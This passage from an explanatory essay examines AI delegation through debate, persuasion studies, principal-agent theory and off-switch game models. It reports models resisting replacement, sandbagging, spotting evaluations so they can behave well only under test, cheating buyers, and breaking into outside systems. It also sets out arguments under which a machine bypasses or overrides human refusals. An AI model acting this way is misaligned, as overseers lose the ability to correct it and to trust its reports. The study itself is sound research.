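Three models reduce the error by only 8% with $r = 0.77$, while three forecasters reduce it by 32% with $r = 0.2$. However, some shared error in forecasting is unavoidable. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads make the same error, even if neither has influenced the other. The legal questions are a better test of shared misconceptions because they have answers that a model could have known.

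The shop owner would probably learn more from a different kind of check, such as running the merge on a copy of the database and calling twenty of the customers whose records it changed. A later section covers how far human and automated reviewers of commands miss the same things.

### AI debate

AI safety researchers have tried to use disagreement between AI systems to supervise them. In *AI debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a less capable judge, usually a person or a weaker model. Debate is mainly meant for training, with the judge's verdict as the reward, so each system learns to say what wins. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

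For example, suppose the engineer's estimate has 1,024 items and he claims that they add up to $3 million, although the true total is $2.9 million. His opponent asks for the total of each half. At least one of these totals must be false too, or they won't add up to $3 million. The opponent chooses a false one and asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten rounds only one item remains, perhaps a $4,000 valve that the engineer has entered at $104,000. The councillors can compare that price with the supplier's quotation without checking the other 1,023 items. If the engineer's total had been correct, his opponent would have found no false half to pursue.

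Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate in 2018, proved a general version of this result. A judge with limited computing power can reach correct answers to problems far too complex for him to solve alone, if two powerful debaters break them into pieces he can judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original proof assumed the debaters have unlimited computing power, which means the opponent can always find the false half.

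A real opponent may not be able to find the flaw in an expert's argument. Suppose the engineer's case for his plan depends on a hundred technical claims all being true. His opponent is sure that one of them is false, perhaps because the conclusion contradicts a measurement, but she cannot tell which. If she has to pick one to dispute, she has a 1% chance of picking correctly. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had arisen unplanned in experiments. A dishonest debater can win by turning an easy question into a set of hard ones, even though both debaters know that the argument has a flaw.

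One solution, proposed in 2024, is to require debaters to present the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. This prevents them from hiding flaws in the argument, but it also gives up most of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks the argument into claims, and the *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability she considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator could give every claim 99%. The prover knows that one of the hundred is false, but she can't tell which one either, so she can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong. She also hasn't established her conclusion, because it depends on all hundred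 claims, and a 1% doubt about each adds up to too much doubt about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can always win as well, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims do not much affect the conclusion. A safety case that relies on twenty separate tests may be stable if any few of them could fail without changing the conclusion. An honest engineer whose only argument is a chain of a hundred necessary steps will lose, because such a chain is not stable. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and a later version corrected this.) The method therefore protects the council from bad plans but also rejects some good ones, leaving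 the council with its default.

Even an honest winner might use a debate for other purposes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who answer truthfully and follow the rules may still pass on information that they should not disclose. Also, if both debaters have learned the same false belief, neither has a reason to attack it, so the judge never hears it challenged.

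### Experiments with weaker judges

The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used models much weaker than those of 2026. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without it, while human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. The judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by having them draft several arguments and keeping the most convincing one.

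Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen, debate again did better than letting the judge answer alone. The results were mixed when the judge had the same material.

This distinction limits how far the experiments apply to the council. A judge who has not read a story can understand a sentence from it as soon as a debater quotes it, so the debate turns hidden information into hard information. The councillors could read every page of the corrosion tests and still not know what the results mean. They are closer to Kenton and colleagues' judges in the tasks where debate did not reliably help.

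### A judge who can be persuaded

Debate also relies on a judge who responds more to good arguments than to bad ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reasons to doubt that listeners respond this way, at least when they hear only one side. In four experiments with 6,923 people, listeners held a written conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, the persuader tried to change the listener's opinion on a British policy question.

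On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children persuaded people to give an extra 6.6 pence of a £1 bonus to the charity, compared with an extra 21.3 pence for the AI.

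The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

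Listeners could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the listener's feeling that the persuader had made things up was 0.05. Goldman's hope that a layperson can learn something from how an expert argues therefore looks weaker when the expert is an AI system, which can answer every objection fully and immediately without the knowledge or preparation this used to take.

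No second system disputed the AI's claims in these experiments, so the results do not refute AI debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, where both sides had an advocate, more persuasive debaters helped the judges. The first results are directly relevant to the shop owner, who usually hears from one agent about its own proposal. She could ask for fewer and shorter reasons, and check one of them. The experiments do not show that this would make her decisions more accurate, but it would reduce the amount of argument on which the AI's advantage seems to depend.

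Knowing the subject gives less protection than one might expect. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 points among better informed ones. A warning may help, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it was trying to persuade them. But 95.7% of that chatbot's claims passed a test of accuracy, so people who discounted its claims were mostly discounting accurate information. A council that learns to distrust its engineer's enthusiasm likewise risks discounting accurate advice.

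The participants were volunteers from an online panel who talked to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does not help a shop owner who clicks "allow" half a minute after reading the agent's explanation. A council can hear both engineers one evening and vote a few weeks later, although the experiments do not show whether the effect would fade by then.

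## Which assumptions hold when the agent is an AI system

Economists developed the theory of delegation for agents with something to gain or lose. The town's engineer prefers a large plant, investigates only if he expects to benefit, and wants to keep his job. The shop owner's AI agent has no career or salary, so results that depend on such motives may not apply to it.

### Bias without interests

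Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most present-day AI agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", meaning goals they would pursue against their users' instructions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept only part of the principal-agent framing. They think its vocabulary of authorised actions, reports and limits suits AI agents well, but they reject its assumption that the agent has interests of its own, which the principal must align with hers through incentives.

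Neither paper concludes that AI agents reliably do what their users want. Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score doesn't fully capture the developers' aim, training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Suppose the developer of the shop owner's agent scored practice runs by how many duplicates it removed. Merging the records of the father and daughter who are both called J. Moreau would have raised the score, so training would have encouraged such merges. Baum and colleagues therefore replace divergent interests with misaligned dispositions, which an agent may have acquired in training or developed later.

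*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defends the original framing. It cites experiments in which language models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, for example when a model learned that it was about to be replaced. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge similar findings in a footnote. These results come from controlled or simulated settings, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how often a shop owner would encounter it.

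The dispute has little effect on the case for a ceiling, because a ceiling limits overspending equally well whether an AI system overspends because of its training or an engineer overspends to protect his reputation.

Whether the agent responds strategically matters more for advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can credibly communicate only coarse categories because he offsets any correction the principal makes. A system with a fixed skew would not do this. If it always recommended $1 million too much, the council could subtract $1 million and get the right figure, and its average loss would fall from 0.031 to zero. This works only if the skew is stable and the council knows its size.

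### Instructions as incomplete contracts

A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify what to do in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every situation, it costs too much to write down all the ones they can foresee, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. In one of their examples, a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase on the way because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

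A human worker would walk around a vase in his path even if his contract didn't mention vases. He knows what people expect of him, and the law reads some unwritten obligations into his contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems need a way to draw on the same norms, because no designer could list them all.

The shop owner's instruction to merge duplicates is incomplete in this sense, because it doesn't mention relatives who share an initial or what should happen to unpaid invoices. Language models have an advantage over the robot because their training text is full of human expectations, and a good model might well ask about the Moreaus. But Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can check and correct a subordinate's understanding in conversation, whereas talking to an AI agent may not change its underlying dispositions. They want the principal to write down her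 rules, values and conditions for asking in advance, and to revise them after inspecting the results. The owner would probably add a rule about relatives only after a bad merge.

Someone also has to decide the cases that a contract leaves open. An employer can usually do this by giving further orders, but the buyer of a commercial AI system shares this power with the vendor. Park calls this *stacked delegation*, because the vendor has already set the system's limits through training. Park compared versions of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, from before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to.

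### Costlier recommendations for wealthier users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured a bias that users had not asked for. They had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. The 32 invented users differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The models could look up these details or find clues in the user's email. Wealthy and poor users made identical requests, such as a flight to Chicago for a meeting.

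Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data. The price gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

These gaps do not show that the agents served anyone badly, because wealthier people may prefer better seats. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore also had users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. (The paper's discussion describes the $208 as the excess over the cheapest option, but it is the difference between the two groups. The cheapest flight cost $91, though an average of five recommendations would exceed that even if the agent picked the five cheapest.)

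A user with a veto can reject all five flights, but she cannot see that someone poorer would have received a cheaper list. The models rarely disclosed that they had weighed price against anything else. A firm price limit worked better than a request for something cheap, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This limit is the practical equivalent of the ceiling on an engineer's spending, and a user can set it without knowing anything about air fares.

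The size of the bias also depended on what the agent had read. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 on flights after reading two emails and $91 with access to the whole inbox. A traveller could therefore hardly work out the right correction for her own inbox, whereas the council could subtract a constant $1 million from its engineer's figure.

The study used invented people who were either clearly rich or clearly poor, and each made a single request. The gaps may be smaller for real users with less obvious finances.

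### Language models as sellers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports simulations of a credence goods market in which a language model could cheat. GPT-5.1 played both sides of the market, with four sellers and four buyers in each simulation. Buyers had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

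In the version with a single round and no rules against cheating, sellers without a stated objective always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. They set an average price of 8 for the expensive treatment. A buyer who expected to be cheated could therefore expect

$$0.5 \times 10 - 8 = -3,$$

and no buyer entered the market. One sentence telling the seller to care only about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, removed nearly all the fraud.

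This is some evidence that a model can exploit a buyer's ignorance without being told to be selfish, but it doesn't show that the model has interests. The prompt included instructions to stay in character as a participant and find a strategy for the game. A model trained on many descriptions of economic games might treat these as instructions to earn as much as possible.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) compares human and AI sellers, although the AI was an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 30% of human sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer, so most were honest even though nobody could punish them. The AI sellers were often dishonest unless their instructions told them to consider the buyer. Models of delegation usually assume that agents are selfish. That assumption understated the honesty of the human sellers and of the AI when it had a suitable objective,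 but it was more accurate for the AI without an objective.

### Effort without a private benefit

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent investigates less when the principal checks more, because he is less likely to get his favourite project. An AI agent has no private benefit to lose when the shop owner overrules it. Its thoroughness depends instead on its training, its instructions and how much computing time someone pays for.

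The earlier example can be recalculated with the agent's probability of being informed, $e$, fixed at 0.71. The principal still gets 1 from her favourite project and 0.6 on average from the agent's. If she checks as much as is worthwhile, her payoff is

$$0.6e + \frac{(1-0.6e)^2}{2c},$$

where $c$ is the cost parameter of checking. The first term is what she would get by relying on the agent, and the second is the net gain from checking.

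| | $c = 2$ | $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when the agent's effort responds | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Payoff when $e$ stays at 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

If the agent's effort is fixed, the principal does worse when checking becomes harder, because the second term falls as $c$ rises for any $e$. Anything that makes an AI agent's work easier to check therefore helps her. This also holds if she can buy more effort by paying for computing time, because she then chooses the effort herself.

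She also no longer has a reason to give up the formal right. A human agent with that right would have investigated until he was certain, which gave her 0.60. An AI agent's $e$ is fixed at 0.71, so giving up the right leaves her with only $0.6 \times 0.71 = 0.43$. In this model she should keep the right to overrule an AI agent, even if she seldom knows enough to use it.

A human subordinate may hide information that would help the shop owner check his work, because he fears losing a favourite project. The AI agent doesn't have this motive. She can ask it which ten merges it is least sure about, though its answer may be wrong for other reasons.

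The assumption of fixed effort may not always hold for AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed in tests. The example requires only that more checking by the principal does not reduce the agent's effort, but a model trained to avoid scrutiny could violate that weaker assumption too.

### Penalties, reputation and replacement

A penalty deters an agent who expects to be caught and cares about the loss. Rauba and colleagues suggest that designers can shape AI behaviour with rewards and penalties, as they would for human agents. But while a company can pay a miner a bonus for finding gold, it is unclear what a similar payment to the shop owner's AI agent would be. During training, a developer can use scores to make some actions more likely than others. This changes the system's behaviour without requiring it to fear anything, and is closer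 to teaching than to deterrence.

The owner usually cannot retrain the model. She can change its instructions, or she can stop using it, in which case the vendor loses a customer. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal's power to revoke the agent's authority to act for her from the system owner's power to shut the system down. The system owner may be the vendor. For penalties, principal-agent theory seems to fit the relationship with the vendor better than the relationship with the software, because a vendor has revenue, a reputation and assets that a court can reach.

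Reputation did little to discipline the AI sellers in Erlei and Meub's simulations. In the 16-round version, some buyers could recognise sellers who had cheated them before. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition reduced under-treatment by about six percentage points, but it remained very common. Buyers' total earnings rose from $103 to $184. When sellers were explicitly selfish, recognition instead lowered buyers' earnings from $160 to $55. The buyers were also language models, and they returned to dishonest sellers once prices were low enough. The results may therefore reflect the buyers' failure to punish cheating as much as the sellers' indifference to reputation.

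Testing before use could replace some of this discipline. Chen and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), propose giving an AI system tests that it cannot distinguish from real tasks. If the system remembers imperfectly and the principal can run enough tests, a misaligned system either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. This would be harder with a human engineer, who would soon notice that the council kept asking him to design the same plant.

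Suppose that an agent makes a harmful merge in 5% of test cases. The chance of seeing at least one in 60 tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} = 95\%.$$

If it recognises nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 26%. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated, so this is a practical concern.

The shop owner could run such a test without reading commands. She could make a small database of customers she knows personally, including some relatives who share an initial, and see which records the agent merges. A good result would apply only to the model she tested, so she would have to repeat the test if the vendor changed the model.

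### Records and reasons

Software makes it more feasible to replay an agent's reasoning or rerun the agent with one fact changed, which the council cannot do with its engineer. An agent's software can log every command, and researchers with access to a model can examine its internal parameters.

Rauba and colleagues explain why this does not remove the information asymmetry. An agent works from a limited stretch of text that its supervisor may not have seen. Its parameters are numbers whose combined effect is hard to interpret, even for someone who can read each one. Users often cannot see the intermediate reasoning, and the explanation they receive may have been written after the decision. For the shop owner, full access to all this would be like having the engineer's files without a chemist to interpret them.

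A traveller can learn more by changing the inputs and comparing the results, even if she doesn't know how the model works. She could give the agent the same request several times with access to her email and several times without it. If the recommendations are consistently more expensive with access, she has learned that they depend on it, which no explanation on the screen would have revealed. In Priyanshu and colleagues' experiment, when agents could see only the subject lines of emails, none of the 13 models showed a statistically significant wealth gap.

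Buyers may also be able to read the instructions that give an AI seller its objective, which they cannot do with a human seller's motives. In another of Erlei's experiments, people could let an AI sell on their behalf and choose its objective. When buyers could see that objective, sellers who had told their AI to consider the buyer's interests attracted most of the business, and the market became much more efficient. These gains disappeared when the objective was hidden. The experiment guaranteed that the disclosed instruction was the one in use, but buyers in real markets would need some assurance of this.

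### When the AI may be friend or foe

A principal who cannot determine an AI's goals can limit the information she gives it. Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who must decide which patients to treat. She does not know whether the AI is perfectly aligned with her or acts to cause as much harm as possible. Correct treatment is worth 1, unnecessary treatment is worth −1, and no treatment is worth 0.

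She knows that 40 out of 100 patients need treatment, but not which ones. Without more information she treats nobody. She could give the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and ask how it relates to the need for treatment. At best, all 40 in the smaller group need treatment and the AI reports this correctly, so she gains 40.

At worst, those same 40 people need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so this lie is consistent with everything she knows. She treats those 60, none of whom need it, and loses 60.

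A less informative attribute limits the damage. If the attribute separates 19 patients from the other 81, then even if all 40 patients in need were among the 81, they would be slightly less than half of that group. The AI therefore cannot persuade her to treat the larger group and can mislead her only about the 19.

| What the AI can distinguish | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
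| A group of 19 patients | +19 | −19 |
| A group of 40 patients | +40 | −60 |

If she weights the best case by her probability that the AI is aligned, the small group is worth the risk when that probability is above 50%. Moving to the larger group is worth it only above about 66%. These thresholds are cautious because the worst case combines a hostile AI with bad luck about the attribute. In general, Fudenberg and Liang find that she should let the AI single out rare groups with a high need for treatment and treat everyone else alike.

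The shop owner can limit her exposure more directly by letting the agent change only 200 of the four thousand records at first. If she has a backup of the rest, the agent can get at most 200 records wrong. Users can also withhold information from ordinary personal agents, but it has to be the right information. In the study of wealthy and poor users, blocking financial data reduced flight gaps from between $74 and $198 to roughly $10 to $20. Blocking only employment data raised Claude Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317 a month.

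*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, even if the AI is more capable than the principal. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the council should let an engineer with a moderate bias decide, which concerned one kind of decision, with a known bias and a known range of needs. A principal who delegates every decision can't rely on the bias being small wherever it matters.

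### Decisions that never become proposals

A principal can veto only what someone puts before her. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI secretary sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 an hour and she spends half a minute approving each, an eight-hour day's output takes her 2 hours and 40 minutes, so she still does much of the work herself. Reviewing only weekly totals would save time, but she might not notice a breach of confidentiality until after the message had gone out.

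Baum and colleagues propose that the agent act within limits set in advance and ask for approval when specified conditions arise. The surrounding software can easily enforce some conditions, for example by stopping every message to an address outside the university. Others require the agent's judgement. If the secretary must ask before revealing unpublished work, it first has to recognise that a sentence reveals some. Suppose that ten messages a day need the leader's attention and the agent recognises 90% of them. One message a day then goes out without her having a chance to refuse it, even if she judges the other nine perfectly.

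An agent may also act outside the area where people expected it to work. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The agents' tasks involved attacking computers, and Anthropic said that its tests had been misconfigured, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an agent tidying a database would do the same. They do show that the limits in an agent's instructions can differ from the limits the software enforces. Requiring approval for access to the order database would not stop an agent from using a password it found elsewhere to reach the payment system, unless the software blocked that route or required approval there too.

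## Whether an AI system has reason to accept a refusal

Software can enforce some refusals without the agent's cooperation, but it cannot block every route to every result. The fourth premise of the argument for control, that the agent obeys a refusal, therefore also depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

One way to make the premise true is to build a machine whose own goal gives it a reason to obey. In models of such machines, the goal is the quantity the machine maximises, and its beliefs are the probabilities it uses to do so.

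### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that shares the human's goal but is unsure what serves it. The machine is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The human knows $U$, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values.

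A human who judges perfectly allows the action when $U$ is positive and refuses when it is negative, so waiting yields $\max(U,0)$, the larger of $U$ and 0. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as much as $U$ and at least as much as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do alone, so waiting is never worse. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$, because her refusal is evidence about what she wants. The machine would gain nothing by allowing for a random power cut, since that would provide no such evidence.

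Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$ on average, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 1.4. If the human wrongly refuses good actions and wrongly approves bad ones at the same rate $\varepsilon$, waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 2 \times (1-\varepsilon) - 0.3 \times 3 \times \varepsilon = 1.4 - 2.3\varepsilon.$$

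This beats acting as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.39. The same threshold applies after the human has refused. Her refusal makes harm likely enough that the machine does better to stop, unless her error rate is above the threshold, in which case acting still has a positive expected payoff.

Wrongful approvals matter much less to the machine's choice than wrongful refusals do. A human who approves everything good and 90% of what is bad still makes waiting worth $1.4 - 0.81 = 0.59$. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 0.5, the same as acting. But if she refuses one proposal in five at random, waiting is worth only 0.4. In general, if she refuses a share $s$ of the bad actions and a share $r$ of the good ones, waiting is better than acting when

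$$0.9s > 1.4r.$$

Rubber-stamping therefore leaves the human unprotected, but it gives the machine no reason to bypass her. The machine does have a reason to bypass a principal who, to be safe, refuses whatever she doesn't understand. On this theory, the machine has a reason to obey only a principal who can tell good proposals from bad, so the fourth premise holds only if the second does.

Equal error rates are a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs less when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the human in the example would approve 88% of the good actions and 5% of the bad ones, and waiting would be worth 1.19. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of human irrationality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the extreme case of a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way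 to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has very poor judgement, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

### How knowledge weakens the reason to defer

The machine in the example knows very little about its proposal. Suppose it learns more and becomes more confident that the action is good. The payoffs are still +2 and −3, and the human still errs equally in both directions.

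| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 1.40 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

A machine that knows more than the human overseeing it has less reason to defer. If it already knows that an action is good, then by its own assessment it gains nothing by asking and risks a mistaken refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human never errs.

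This is the economists' case for delegation from the agent's point of view. The machine shares the human's goal, so it has no bias, and a principal loses nothing by letting an unbiased and better-informed agent decide. The shop owner, however, cannot check whether her agent shares her goal or is as well informed as its calculations assume.

The gain from waiting also shrinks as the machine's confidence grows. At 99% confidence, the gain is only 0.03 even with a perfect judge, so acting is better if the delay lowers the payoff by more than that. The human's answer also matters less if the machine can learn the same thing elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes the human is the only source of information about the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this work, treats that as a separate condition alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a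 reasonably rational human.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine less sure what its owner wants. A machine with almost no idea of that could not tell which of a hundred possible merges to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the machine more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more options.

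### Learning from fallible orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) replace the single decision with a series of orders. The human knows her own preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot works out her preferences from all the orders so far. They prove that a robot that does this correctly performs at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The learning robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her.

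For example, suppose that 20% of the shop owner's decisions about a certain kind of merge are slips, and that her agent starts with even odds on whether she wants such merges. Each approval multiplies the odds by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. After four approvals and one refusal, the odds are 64 to 1 that she wants them, so the agent would treat the refusal as a slip and merge the records.

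That is the right decision if the five cases are alike. But suppose the fifth pair of records belongs to the father and daughter who are both called J. Moreau, and the agent's model of the owner's wishes does not include family relationships. Then the refusal was correct, and the agent has explained it away because it cannot represent the owner's reason.

Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. Robots whose models left out features the human cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than one that always followed orders.

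Milli and colleagues therefore suggest giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and having them obey unconditionally at first. During this period the robot checks whether its model can explain the orders it receives, and it keeps obeying if the model fits badly. In simulations with ten initial rounds of obedience, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

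### When each side sees part of the situation

A machine might fail to defer for reasons other than human error. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) assume a perfectly rational human who shares all her goals with the machine but lacks some of its information.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was written for the old system or the new one, and the user does not. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

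| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with the new system approves, because it would be worth +2. The average payoff is 1. Now suppose that the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The average becomes

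$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = 1.75.$$

The best joint plan therefore bypasses the user half the time, although she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

The assistant could remove the conflict by telling her which code it is. It could then always ask, she would refuse exactly the two harmful combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But this assumes that the user can use what she is told. If the difference between the two kinds of code means nothing to her, the message does not help, and the machine still has reason to act alone.

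Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these cases, giving the human more information sometimes makes the machine defer less. In a variant where the user's version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, if she knows only the first digit, the assistant should always ask before running code. If she knows the full number, it should ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, because only this policy lets the pair avoid the worst outcome and still run the code in every other case. Her extra knowledge raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but she takes part in fewer decisions.

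Garber and colleagues argue that there can be reason to object to a plan even if it gives the user the highest payoff, because the payoff in such a model may not capture everything she cares about. For instance, the experiments on decision rights showed that many people value deciding for themselves, and the payoff leaves this out.

### Why proofs of deference are fragile

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the original game's assumptions that the machine reads the human's wishes correctly and that it values information.

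Suppose an assistant thinks a hotel room could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to a traveller, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 40.5. But the assistant might mishear the traveller, or she might not be honest with herself about what she wants. If the answer the assistant receives is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so an error rate of about 1.2% removes the reason to defer.

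This threshold is so low partly because the worst outcome in the example is mild. With the payoffs of +2 and −3, a machine equally confident of a good result would tolerate an error rate of 14%. But Neth points out that any error rate above zero is too high for a sufficiently confident machine.

He also distinguishes learning the answer from deferring to it. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book the room whichever answer it heard. Hearing the answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, but being bound by it is worth only 39.7. A machine can therefore have a reason not to obey an answer even when it loses nothing by hearing it.

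Neth accepts that a machine ought to disregard a refusal that is probably a mistake, provided the machine starts from reasonable probabilities about what people want. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, which they cannot do. If obedience depends on the machine's starting probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth imagines a machine so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it carries the plan out without asking, even though the plan would also turn the sky permanently orange.

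The assumption that the machine values information rests on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem requires a machine that maximises its average payoff and is certain to revise its probabilities correctly. Neth notes that some cautious decision rules, which give extra weight to the worst outcome, can favour avoiding information because it might mislead. Exact revision is also computationally impractical in complex cases, so an advanced machine would probably allow for errors in its own revisions.

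Neth concludes that a proof of deference based on strong assumptions may apply to few real machines, and that little can be proved from weaker assumptions that apply to many. He adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these proofs. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that, in experiments on current models, whether a model accepted shutdown depended heavily on how clearly its instructions told it to do so.

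### Making obedience a requirement

Designers could instead require the machine always to accept a refusal, whatever it estimates about the human's judgement.

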